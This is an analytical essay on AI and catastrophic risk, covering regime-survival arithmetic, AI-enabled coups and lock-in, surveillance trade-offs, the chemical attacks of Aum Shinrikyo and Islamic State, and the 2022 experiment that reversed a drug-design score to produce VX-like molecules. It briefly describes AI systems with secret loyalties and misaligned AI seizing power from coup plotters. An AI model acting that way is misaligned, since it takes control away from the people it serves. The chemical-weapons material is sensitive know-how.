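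Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If they were short-lived by nature, he thinks totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. If future rulers could learn from past failures and stay in power indefinitely, it would be one of the most important such risks.

### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has the same probability h of collapsing in every year, then

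P(still in power after t years) = (1 − h)^t

median life = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − h)

A regime with a 2% yearly chance of collapse has a median life of about 34 years, and one with a 0.1% chance has a median life of about 693 years. Geddes and colleagues' data cover 280 autocratic regimes over 4,587 country-years. If all 280 had collapsed within the period, the rate would have been about 6% a year. Some did not, so the true average was somewhat lower. The rate also depends on what counts as a collapse. Djuve and colleagues use a broader definition, and in the country-years that both datasets cover, they count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes.

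When the yearly chances from each cause are small, the total is roughly their sum. The table divides a 2% total among five causes and shows guesses at how near-total surveillance might change each one. All the figures are invented.

| Cause of collapse | Yearly chance before | Yearly chance with near-total surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Coup | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Change led by the rulers | 0.5% | 0.4% |
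| Foreign defeat | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Crisis over succession | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Total | 2.0% | 0.95% |
| Median life | 34 years | 73 years |

In this example, surveillance prevents most revolts and coups but only about doubles the regime's median life. Even if it removed every danger except foreign defeat, the remaining annual risk of 0.2% would give a median of 346 years. To reach 0.1%, the risk of foreign defeat would also have to fall.

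Even with a 0.1% yearly chance of collapse, the regime would not be permanent. It would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. It would last 1,000 years on average, which is a thousandth of the future if humanity has a million years left. To have an even chance of lasting those million years, its yearly chance of collapse would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million.

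If humanity is likely to die out soon anyway, a regime needs far less stability to last for the rest of history, though the future it spoils is also shorter. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% a century, as in the earlier example about background risk, and the regime does not change it. A regime with a 0.1% yearly chance of collapse would then have about a 69% chance of still being in power when humanity ended.

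Nobody knows the yearly risk of collapse for a regime with advanced AI, and averaging the possible risks understates its chance of lasting. Suppose there is a 90% chance that such a regime is an ordinary one, with a 2% yearly risk of collapse, and a 10% chance that it is extremely stable, with a yearly risk of 0.001%. The average risk is 1.8%, which would imply a 1-in-77-million chance of lasting a thousand years. The actual chance in this example is about 10%, nearly all of it from the extremely stable case. The record of past regimes is therefore reassuring only to the extent that AI cannot create a kind of regime with no precedent.

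Caplan (Econlib, 2008) estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years, though he acknowledged that the figure involved guesswork. If such a government had a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, his estimate would imply roughly a 14% chance that one emerges in the first place.

### Replacing the people a ruler needs

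Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could make totalitarian regimes last much longer. With AI watching people, an ever smaller group could control the population without enlisting millions of citizens as functionaries. They expect persuasive AI and autonomous weapons to add to this power, perhaps permanently. They also note that a dictator's death has often given people a chance to overthrow a regime, whereas AI systems that helped run the state would be hard to "kill". Their argument covers revolt, defection and succession, but much of it relies on technologies other than surveillance.

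Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) concentrate on how somebody could take power in the first place. In *AI-enabled coups*, they start from the fact that even a would-be dictator with tanks needs people to drive them. Refusals by soldiers and officials have been an important protection, and AI that could do their work would remove it. They describe three dangers:

- a leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him alone
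- somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others then install in the army or the government
- a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons

All three could also help a ruler stay in power. A ruler can use surveillance to identify threats, but he also needs someone or something to act on the information. An automated army would not side with protesters, and automated censors would not leak documents. A ruler who had them could reduce the chance of a revolt or a coup in the invented table further than surveillance alone would allow.

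Relying on AI in this way would also endanger the ruler. A contributor to the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* thinks that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems, meaning AI that pursues its own goals, to seize power. The plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to check it, because most people would oppose the plan. An AI takeover would end the ruler's tyranny without freeing the people living under it.

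*AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most ambitious claim about permanence. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can) would make it technically possible to preserve a complex set of values exactly, and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for millions of years and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift from their founders' aims because people forget, reinterpret and die. A digital system could store a full record of the original values, or a copy of an AI system that holds them, and regularly check its working copies against what it had stored.

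Storing copies in many places protects the values against accidents. If each of five copies has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same year is 1 in 10 billion. Surviving copies can replace any that are lost. The calculation fails if one event, such as a world war or a flaw in software that all five copies share, could destroy them together. Finnveden and colleagues therefore identify two main ways a well-built institution could fall, a worldwide catastrophe and deliberate action by intelligent opponents. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set the institution up and given it the means to defend itself.

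Their conclusion is about what would be feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may be the most important in history because of AI, calls lock-in one of the weakest points of his own case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Two AI systems with the same perfect record of a ruler's values could also disagree about how to apply them to a situation the ruler never imagined, much as judges disagree about an old constitution.

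### Rival states

Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime's survival depends mainly on managing succession, and that rival states make this harder. A regime that exists alongside freer countries must let its future leaders learn from them, or it will fall dangerously behind. But what those people learn abroad may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could avoid this problem. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the main political danger, and technology that helps solve the succession problem as the main technological one. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people who suffered under a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere.

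*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by 80,000 Hours, says a regime could achieve lasting stability only if it dominated a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking control of a great power or a world government, and then eliminated outside competition, internal resistance and social change. No totalitarian state has come close to doing this. Martin rates this kind of expansionist totalitarianism low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity. He thinks AI is more likely to make governments somewhat more authoritarian, which he does not consider an existential risk. His main reservation is about tools of mass persuasion, which he finds hard to analyse.

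The reply is that AI might remove the rivals. A country that gained a large lead in AI could conceivably conquer the others or dictate terms to them, and a lead of a few years might be enough if progress were very fast. Freer countries could also become tyrannies one by one, leaving no example of a better life anywhere. Even then, separate regimes would be less stable as a group than a single one. If ten regimes each had an independent 0.1% yearly chance of collapse, there would be an even chance that at least one fell within about 69 years. People elsewhere might learn from its collapse, but judging by the record since 1946, another autocracy could easily take its place.

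### Poor information, mistakes and infighting

Rulers who punish criticism struggle to learn what people think, because everybody has a reason to lie to them. AI could help by analysing what people do and what they say in private. But people who know software reads their messages may stop putting their views in writing, and local officials can falsify the records the software uses. A ruler might then have far more data and still be surprised by a revolt.

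Rare events are hard to predict even from accurate data. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are plotting against the government. A system that correctly flags 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be plotters. A democracy might abandon such a system, but a tyranny could restrict the movements of everyone flagged, or screen them again. A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave about 980 plotters and 1,000 innocent people. False alarms therefore hinder a tyranny less than a government that cares about the innocent, although each wrongful arrest may create a new opponent.

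A regime can also make mistakes unrelated to dissent, and silencing critics may let bad economic policies continue for longer. Djuve and colleagues find that low incomes and slow or negative growth are associated with a higher chance of regime breakdown, and that low incomes are strongly associated with popular uprisings in particular. AI could counter this by making the country richer, and the regime would then gain stability from growth as well as surveillance. Rulers might also use AI to test their policies, if they let it report bad news.

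Caplan expects infighting to bring down most totalitarian regimes. Replying to a reader on Econlib, he says Orwell "grossly underrated" conflict between factions inside the party, which rules forever in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Even if propaganda could make ordinary people believe anything, elites would still compete for the top positions.

A ruler with loyal AI systems could reduce this conflict by depending on fewer people, as Davidson and colleagues fear. But concentrating power in one person also has drawbacks for the regime. Geddes and colleagues find that it makes military regimes more durable but party-led regimes less durable, and the ruler's death then becomes more dangerous for the regime. To escape both problems, the regime would need an AI system that could take the ruler's place or medicine that kept him alive indefinitely, and either would require much more than today's surveillance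 technology.

### The surveillance dilemma

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology may one day let small groups devastate civilisation. If anyone could build a weapon that destructive at home, the authorities might have to monitor every home. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings in real time, and human officers review anything suspicious. According to *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay, Bostrom thinks the world should consider this kind of surveillance to the extent that the hypothesis is true. Futurism described his position less carefully, as an argument that mass surveillance "will be necessary".

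Kallenborn and Ackerman fear that surveillance adopted against terrorists could end in tyranny. Hendrycks and colleagues share this fear, and think that restricting advanced AI to a trusted few could have the same result. Martin calls one version of this "mission creep", in which surveillance that was necessary at first gradually acquires other uses. Caplan fears that a world government created to deal with global catastrophic risks could end in tyranny too, and he sees the history of totalitarianism as a reason for moderation and inaction.

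If extinction and permanent tyranny are about equally bad, surveillance improves humanity's long-run prospects only when

fall in the chance of extinction > rise in the chance of permanent tyranny

Suppose universal surveillance would cut the chance of extinction this century from 2% to 1%, but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 0.5% to 2%. The combined risk would rise from 2.5% to 3%. If surveillance raised the chance of tyranny only to 1%, the combined risk would fall to 2%. Nobody can estimate these numbers well enough to know whether surveillance would lower the combined risk, and the people who would control the system have an interest in exaggerating the threat from terrorists and understating the danger they pose themselves.

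Chemical weapons are a poor reason to risk permanent tyranny, though pathogens are a stronger one. If chemical weapons carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, a surveillance system that removed that risk but added a 1-in-100,000 risk of permanent tyranny would increase existential risk overall. The system might still save many lives, but people would have to weigh those lives against the loss of freedom, as they do with any other police power.

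Surveillance is also only one possible defence. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions whether many people want to cause a global catastrophe, and whether dangerous technologies must keep appearing. One commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another critique of Bostrom, suggests that very good vaccines or protective equipment could counter a dangerous biotechnology without mass surveillance. Another replies that Bostrom would agree that many solutions are possible. Hendrycks and colleagues would limit monitoring to the minimum that makes the risks negligible, and would prevent its use against dissent. For chemical weapons, that minimum may be fairly small, since a government can check who buys dangerous chemicals without listening to everyone's conversations.

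## What past chemical attacks show about the barriers

Terrorists have often used chemicals but have rarely killed many people with them. The Global Terrorism Database lists 400 chemical incidents involving non-state groups between 1990 and 2016, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy. If the attackers failed mostly because they lacked information, an AI system that supplies it could make later attempts far deadlier. It would make much less difference if they lacked practice, privacy, materials or a way to spread the poison.

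### Aum Shinrikyo

Few private groups have had as much money and scientific talent for making weapons as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Shoko Asahara founded it as a yoga school in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and predicted an apocalypse. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek thinks this defeat led the cult to stop preparing to survive the apocalypse and start trying to cause it. One of its leaders estimated its net worth in 1995 at about $1.5 billion, according to Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999). The cult recruited scientists and engineers easily, though most were young and had little experience.

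The cult began with biological weapons. From 1990 it repeatedly sprayed what it hoped were deadly agents around Tokyo, without causing any known illness. It also worked on chemical weapons at the same time, and by late 1994 it had nearly completed a factory for the nerve agent sarin in a building that was supposedly a shrine. Olson says its designers meant it to produce thousands of kilograms a year, nearly enough for battlefield use.

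On the night of 27 June 1994, cult members released sarin in a residential district of Matsumoto, a city northwest of Tokyo, to kill three judges hearing a property dispute involving the cult. The judges survived, but the wind shifted and eight people died in a nearby apartment building, according to Fox News' *Study*. *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, gives a figure of about 140 injured, taken from trial records, while *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* gives about 660.

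Nine months later the cult learned that the police were planning to raid it. On the morning of 20 March 1995, members released sarin on five underground trains heading for the station that serves most of Japan's main ministries and the national police. Japan's Ministry of Justice counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. Olson (1999) gives 12 deaths, and Tokyo Weekender's *On This Day in Japan* gives 14. The cult had also murdered a man in Osaka with another nerve agent, VX. In all, its chemical weapons killed about 22 people.

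Tucker judges in *Toxic Terror* that a conventional bomb would probably have killed more people than the Tokyo attack did. On New Year's Day 2025, one man with a truck killed 14 people in New Orleans. But *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) argues that the Tokyo attack could have caused tens of thousands of casualties if the cult had used better sarin and spread it less crudely. That estimate counts injuries as well as deaths, and the actual attack injured thousands. Still, the death toll was low partly because of mistakes that another group might not repeat.

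### What held the cult back

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the most detailed account of those mistakes. Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and his team interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the main observations from the first edition.

Skeptics often argue that AI won't help terrorists much because weapons work depends on tacit knowledge. Aum's history supports this argument better for biological weapons than for chemical ones. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained person can make a chemical agent by following the recipe. The cult's lead biologist had trained on viruses, had little feel for bacteria, and probably never had an agent that could kill anyone. Danzig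 and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons are probably more accessible than biological ones to terrorists who want to kill large numbers of people.

A chatbot would therefore have taught Aum's chemists little that they needed to know. It might have helped the biologists more by telling them that their product was harmless. But they already had good evidence of that. The mice they tested it on stayed healthy, and a member who nearly drowned in a tank of it did not become ill.

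Lack of skill was more of a problem for the chemists when they tried to work on a large scale. They had repeated accidents, one of which shut the sarin factory in the summer of 1994. The cult then tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers to restart it. Its own scientists already knew how to make sarin, so it presumably wanted the Russians for their experience. An AI system could have made up for some of that missing experience by diagnosing faults or coaching people as they worked, but it could not have given them years of practice. Only controlled tests can measure how much such coaching helps.

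The cult's organisation both helped and harmed the programme. Asahara could immediately assign money and people to it, but he put followers with poor judgement in charge of some of the work, and they exaggerated their progress to please him. The cult also spent time on plasma guns and earthquake machines. Shortly before the sarin attack, a member who was supposed to help release a biological agent at a Tokyo station decided not to load it. An AI adviser might have given Asahara a more accurate account of his projects, if he had asked for one and believed it. It could not have made a reluctant follower obey, but if the cult had needed fewer helpers, there would have been fewer people who might back out.

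A model might have helped the cult most by giving its leaders specialist advice without letting in another person who might talk. About a dozen leaders carried out the attacks themselves, and the leadership did most of the important weapons work. This kept the programmes secret but shut out people with useful skills. The company running the model would have had a record of the conversation, unless the cult used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

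Police pressure was a barrier that advice could have done little about. In 1990 the police arrested three of Aum's leaders for land fraud. The police did not know that the cult was building weapons facilities, but Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled the facilities. Danzig and colleagues conclude that law enforcement can badly disrupt such a programme even if it doesn't deter it. The arrests disrupted Aum's even though the Japanese police were extremely lax. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from a cult building, the police took samples but did not test them until after the Tokyo attack. Japan also had no law at the time that specifically banned making poison gas.

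Aum bought the materials it needed fairly easily on the open market. A group today would probably face closer checks, and although an AI model can explain the regulations, it can't make a supplier break them.

Even after the cult could make sarin, it never found an effective way to spread it. A model could have discussed this problem in theory, but the members would still have had to build and test a device in secret, and the Matsumoto attack would still have depended on the wind that night.

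The cult kept trying after these failures. Danzig and colleagues see failed attempts mainly as a warning, because a group that keeps trying may eventually succeed. Danzig compares this to Russian roulette, in which several empty chambers are no evidence that the next one is empty. If AI shortened the time between attempts, a persistent group could make more of them before the police caught it, even if no single attempt were much better.

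### Chlorine, mustard and ricin

Al-Qaeda in Iraq, the group that later became the Islamic State, used a much simpler weapon. Between October 2006 and June 2007 it carried out about 20 attacks with vehicle bombs that also contained chlorine, an industrial chemical used to treat water. *Islamic State Chemical Weapons* (Binder et al., Combating Terrorism Center, 2018) reports that one attack exposed as many as 300 civilians. But the chlorine did not make the bombs deadlier. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, said people were dying in the blast and "nobody is dying from chlorine".

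The group got better at these attacks over time, but the campaign stopped in mid-2007. American forces were hunting the bomb-makers and arrested a man they believed to be a leader, and the Iraqi government seems to have suspended chlorine shipments. Better advice might have shown the group sooner how little the chlorine added, but it would not have protected the bomb-makers or the chlorine supply.

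The Islamic State had far greater resources than Aum. At its height it had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. It took over the laboratories of the University of Mosul for its chemical weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association. The *Chemical and Biological Weapons Factsheet* from UNITAD, the United Nations investigative team, reports that the group's most senior leaders authorised chemical attacks and paid rewards to the forces that carried them out. The group became the second non-state group, after Aum, to make a chemical warfare agent in any useful quantity.

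The Islamic State made sulphur mustard, which blisters the skin and damages the lungs, but only at low concentrations. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (Strack, 2017, Combating Terrorism Center) found no public evidence that the group ever produced a nerve agent. Strack writes that making low-grade mustard doesn't take much expertise and that the knowledge is widely available. The group was able to make it because it had secure territory, laboratories and materials. The attacks stopped when it lost Mosul in 2017, although many of its experts had probably escaped with their knowledge.

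Strack counts at least 76 chemical attacks by the group, many of them unverified, while Binder and colleagues count possibly 37. Binder and colleagues could confirm only one death from mustard, with 39 probable injuries. According to the American Society of International Law, United Nations investigators have identified more than 3,000 victims of the group's chemical attacks. That figure covers other chemicals too and presumably includes many people who were injured or exposed. On either count, the group wounded or frightened far more people than it killed.

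The closest parallel to a terrorist using a chatbot may be a 2017 plot in Sydney. An Islamic State member in Syria sent two brothers in Australia instructions for a device to release a toxic gas. The brothers could consult an expert, or at least someone with access to experts, from home. They obtained some of the ingredients, but police said they were still "a mile and a half away" from a working device when officers arrested them. Strack sees the plot as evidence that Islamic State could pass its know-how to other countries. The plot also suggests that remote advice left most of the work undone, though we can't know whether the brothers would have finished if they hadn't been arrested. A model could give the same kind of help to thousands of people at once, unlike a single controller in Syria.

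Several jihadists have tried to make ricin, a plant poison. In *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a review in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journalist Peter Bergen describes plots in Britain in 2003, Cologne in 2018 and Gujarat in 2025. None of the plotters managed to use ricin as a weapon. Bergen writes that killing with it takes real expertise. An Eastern Bloc intelligence service almost certainly killed ricin's most famous victim, the Bulgarian defector Georgi Markov, in London in 1978.

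The deadliest private use of poison took place in Guyana in 1978. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* recounts that more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple cult died there after taking cyanide in drinks. Unlike the plotters, the cult did not have to spread anything through the air or get past the police, because it controlled its victims completely. Without those barriers, a common poison killed about 40 times as many people as Aum's nerve agents did.

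### What industrial capacity changes

States have killed far more people with chemical weapons than terrorists have. In the First World War, armies released about 124,000 tonnes of toxic agents, which killed roughly 90,000 people and injured about a million. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing between 3,200 and 5,000 people, most of them civilians. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Most investigators blame the Syrian army, and estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400.

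| Attack or campaign | Attacker | Deaths caused by the chemical |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | Several armies | About 90,000 |
| Halabja, 1988 | Iraqi state | 3,200 to 5,000 |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Probably the Syrian state | Several hundred to over 1,400 |
| Tokyo, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | 12 to 14 |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Aum Shinrikyo | 8 |
| Mustard attacks, 2015–16 | Islamic State | 1 confirmed |
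| Chlorine bombs, 2006–07 | Al-Qaeda in Iraq | None known |

A state can get past most of the barriers that stopped Aum. It can hire experienced engineers, build factories openly or behind military fences, test its weapons on its own land and deliver them with trained crews. Its police protect the programme instead of threatening it. Strack writes that a single bunker at Iraq's largest chemical weapons site held 2,500 rockets filled with sarin. He also writes that if inspectors had missed 1% of Iraq's chemical munitions, thousands would have remained, which implies a stockpile in the hundreds of thousands.

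Advice from a model cannot turn a small group into an organisation of that kind. The Islamic State is a partial exception, because it became something like a state by conquest. Some of its members had reportedly worked in Iraq's old programme, though Strack thinks they were probably junior. The group still did not reach the level Iraq had reached in the 1980s.

Even when produced on an industrial scale, chemical weapons were inefficient at killing people who had protection. In the First World War, armies used more than a tonne of agent for each person it killed, and chemicals caused only about 1% of military deaths. The attack on Halabja was so deadly partly because the people there had almost no protection. Even if each one killed 5,000 people, it would take 160,000 attacks like Halabja to kill a tenth of humanity.

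### Why most terrorists use guns and bombs

Terrorists may also avoid chemical weapons because they have better options. In a 2026 CTC Sentinel article, *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argue that terrorists favour tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Terrorists do experiment, but usually with ordinary objects and rarely with the most advanced science. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but has still not shown a serious ability to use them. Glazzard and his colleagues think the difficulty of making and delivering such weapons largely explains why attacks with them are rare, and they expect that anyone using AI to develop a new one would still need a great deal of skill.

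Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian make a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Terrorist groups are often short of money and under pressure, and a new weapon that fails can embarrass or expose them. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. But Byman and Subrahmanian also call terrorists "capable adopters", who pick up technologies once they are common and easy to use. They expect AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent but doubt it will produce a wave of highly sophisticated attacks.

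Much of this preference depends on the other barriers. If terrorists avoid chemical weapons because they are difficult and unreliable, an AI system that made them easier and more reliable would also weaken the preference. Treating the difficulty as both a technical barrier and a separate reason for choosing guns would count it twice.

Some reasons for restraint would remain even if chemical weapons became easy to make. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that most groups have supporters whom they do not want to harm or disgust. Chapman (2017), in *Islamic State and Al-Nusra*, found that two jihadist groups in Syria used chemical weapons differently, although both were capable of basic chemical attacks and had the same religious and retaliatory justifications for them. Binder and colleagues examined more than 80 issues of the Islamic State's magazines and newspaper and found that the group boasted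 about its drones and even its minor operations, but the issues published within about a week of 16 chemical incidents did not mention chemicals. Its leaders may have been disappointed with the results of the attacks, or afraid of offending their supporters. By early 2017 the group was dropping explosives from small drones, which were cheaper and easier to use than chemical weapons and frightened enemy troops about as effectively.

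Cults and people who hate society in general have no such supporters to lose, and Byman and Subrahmanian consider them the greater danger for mass-casualty attacks. The caution usual among other groups is also least likely to restrain them. Aum, for example, kept trying through years of failure.

### What so few cases can show

None of the 400 incidents in the Global Terrorism Database is known to have killed a thousand people. That is reassuring, but 27 years is a short time in which to look for rare events. If such attacks happened at random once every nine years on average, the chance of seeing none in 27 years would be

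P(no attack) = e^(−27/9) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%

The record therefore makes a rate of one or more every nine years unlikely. It is compatible with a rate of one every 50 years, which would give about a 58% chance of seeing none.

Many failures are also missing from the record. Someone who gives up may never tell anyone, and governments may keep foiled plots secret. Counting these attempts would make the success rate even lower, so the barriers are probably higher than the known cases suggest. But more people may also be trying than anyone realises. Even known attacks can take years to investigate. OPCW inspectors attributed a September 2015 mustard attack on the Syrian town of Marea to the Islamic State only in February 2024 (CBW Magazine, 2024).

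Nearly all of these attackers worked before capable AI existed. Their failures show which barriers mattered, but not how much those barriers would hinder someone who can ask an AI for expert help at any time. Armed groups have since begun using AI to help plan attacks, though the cases Bergen describes did not involve weapons of mass destruction.

Bergen's review is mostly a history of exaggerated fears. After the September 11 attacks, senior American officials were so worried about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction that Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of fears that Iraq had such weapons, which turned out to be wrong. Bergen says the invasion and the civil war killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians. The war also helped bring some of Saddam Hussein's former officials together with members of al-Qaeda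 in the group that later set off the chlorine bombs.

Yet Bergen expects AI and synthetic biology, the design and building of living things, to lower the barriers. He thinks terrorists will probably be able to create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not, and he notes that many terrorists are well educated. He also points to an August 2026 announcement by Stanford University scientists that they had used AI to design and make 16 new viruses, none of them pathogens. He finds the warnings more credible because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians.

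Bergen's reasons differ in strength. Aum had educated scientists too, so education alone is clearly not enough. Industry leaders know their systems well, but few are weapons experts, and they may benefit from making their products sound powerful. The new viruses are better evidence that the technology is changing, although skilled scientists made them in a proper laboratory. These reasons mainly concern biology, and Bergen is more cautious about chemistry. He stresses that the toxic molecules AI has designed are only "potential" weapons, since a list of molecules does not show that anyone could make them or that they would work.

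## Computer experiments in designing toxic molecules

The best-known list of toxic molecules designed by AI comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for treatments for rare diseases. Its scientists produced the list overnight to show how easily someone could misuse drug-design software, and published the results in 2022. They never made any of the new molecules, so the experiment tested only one early step towards a new chemical weapon.

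### The 2022 experiment

Every two years, Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, which works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference on new technologies for scientists and arms-control experts. The invitation often prompts speakers to consider how others could misuse their work, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, a report on the conference. Sean Ekins, the chief executive of Collaborations, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist there, had never thought about misuse before the organisers invited them to speak. Urbina told Chemistry World that they had an answer within five minutes of starting to discuss it. They later published the work with two arms-control specialists, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi.

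The company's program, MegaSyn, invents molecules that might work as drugs. It proposes structures, scores each one, and uses the scores to guide its next proposals. A good drug acts on its target in the body without poisoning the patient, so in simplified form

score = predicted effect on the target − predicted toxicity

For the experiment, the team reversed the preference:

score = predicted effect on the target + predicted toxicity

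Suppose, with invented numbers, that molecule A rates 8 for effect and 1 for toxicity, while molecule B rates 7 and 9. The normal rule subtracts toxicity from effect, so A scores 7 and B scores −2. The reversed rule adds toxicity, so A scores 9 and B scores 16. The team chose a target in the body that both nerve agents and some Alzheimer's drugs act on, and steered the search towards substances like VX, the nerve agent Aum Shinrikyo used in a murder in Osaka.

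The program produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold in under six hours. It ran on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The molecules included VX and other known warfare agents. Many of the unfamiliar molecules were predicted to be more toxic than VX.

The rediscovery of VX is the best evidence that the list was more than nonsense, because the team had not entered VX's exact structure and the training data did not include the known agents. Some commentators asked what the experiment proved if nobody had made any of the molecules. Ekins answers in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that finding VX validated the work and was the point at which to stop. But the team had directed the search towards VX-like substances, which makes the result less surprising. It is also weak evidence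 that the unfamiliar molecules on the list are as deadly as VX.

The figure of 40,000 also deserves some caution, because a stricter threshold would have given a shorter list and nobody checked how many of the new molecules a chemist could make. Other generators have produced a lot of invalid output. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures*, a review, describes a generator of drug-like molecules whose best version produced only 25% valid compounds.

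The experiment did show how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, points out. Shahar Avin, who studies risk at the University of Cambridge, told Chemistry World that it should have been a natural test for anyone with such data, and that the drug industry's shock surprised him more than the result. The computational scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the paper "trivial genius", since nearly everyone in the field knows that a program built to minimise toxicity can also maximise it. But in The Blaze's *An AI designed to find new drugs created 40,000 potential chemical weapons*, Urbina says that people who knew no chemistry would probably generate molecules of little use.

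Some developers now try to prevent this kind of reversal. *HybridMolGen*, a 2026 molecule generator, has a mandatory toxicity filter. But such a filter relies on the same kind of toxicity prediction that the 2022 team reversed, so anyone who can alter the code could remove or reverse it. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* proposes intervening earlier, in the models' training data.

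### Why a predicted poison may be harmless

Toxicologists often express toxicity as an LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, so a lower LD50 means a deadlier substance. A prediction model uses substances with known LD50s to learn which structural features tend to go with low values. It then estimates the LD50 of a new molecule from the features it shares with those substances. "Predicted toxicity" is this estimate, made without testing the molecule on anything.

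For ordinary chemicals, toxicity estimates can be very good. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by 15 experts who met during 2025, cites a system that averaged 87% accuracy across nine toxicity tests and 190,000 chemicals. Repeating the animal tests gave the same result only 81% of the time.

That is less impressive when the property sought is extremely rare, because false alarms would far outnumber real finds, as they would in a search for a few plotters among millions of people. If one candidate molecule in 1,000 were as deadly as VX, and a model correctly classified 87% of the deadly ones and 87% of the rest, fewer than one in a hundred of the molecules it flagged would be that deadly.

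Searching for the highest scores adds another error, because the molecules at the top of a list tend to be those whose toxicity the model has overestimated. If true toxicities and errors are independent and both follow bell curves, then

best guess of true value = average + [V(true) ÷ (V(true) + V(error))] × (predicted value − average)

where V is the variance, a measure of spread. When the errors vary as much as the true values do, the fraction in brackets is one half. On a scale where each step means ten times more toxic, a molecule with a prediction three steps above average is then probably only about one and a half steps above it. It would be some 30 times as toxic as the average molecule, and not 1,000 times. Designers can correct for this if they know how large the errors are, but for unfamiliar molecules they usually don't.

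The molecules in the 2022 experiment fell in a region of their own, well apart from the substances that the toxicity model had learned from. A model may have learned that a certain feature makes a molecule toxic without having seen the cases in which another feature cancels the effect. The body might also break the new molecule down before it did any damage, or the molecule might never reach its target. Von Csefalvay points out that drug developers often meet this problem when drugs that should work, and do work in a test tube, fail in patients.

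Urbina accepts that the list contains false positives, but thinks there is a real possibility that something on it is more potent than VX. He may well be right. If only one molecule in 1,000 were as deadly as predicted, there would still be 40 of them. An attacker would not know which 40, though, and could find out only by making and testing molecules from the list.

### From a molecule on a list to a weapon

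A chemist must first find a way to make the molecule. The product must remain stable in storage and after release, and someone has to produce it in quantity and deliver it to the victims. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes have repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice.

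In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the security scholar Margaret Kosal explains that making a predicted compound and handling it safely until its use take expertise in both chemistry and engineering. This is difficult with known agents and harder with a substance whose properties nobody has studied. Aum's chemists had accidents with sarin even though chemists had known about its dangers for decades, and the makers of a new agent would have to discover its dangers themselves.

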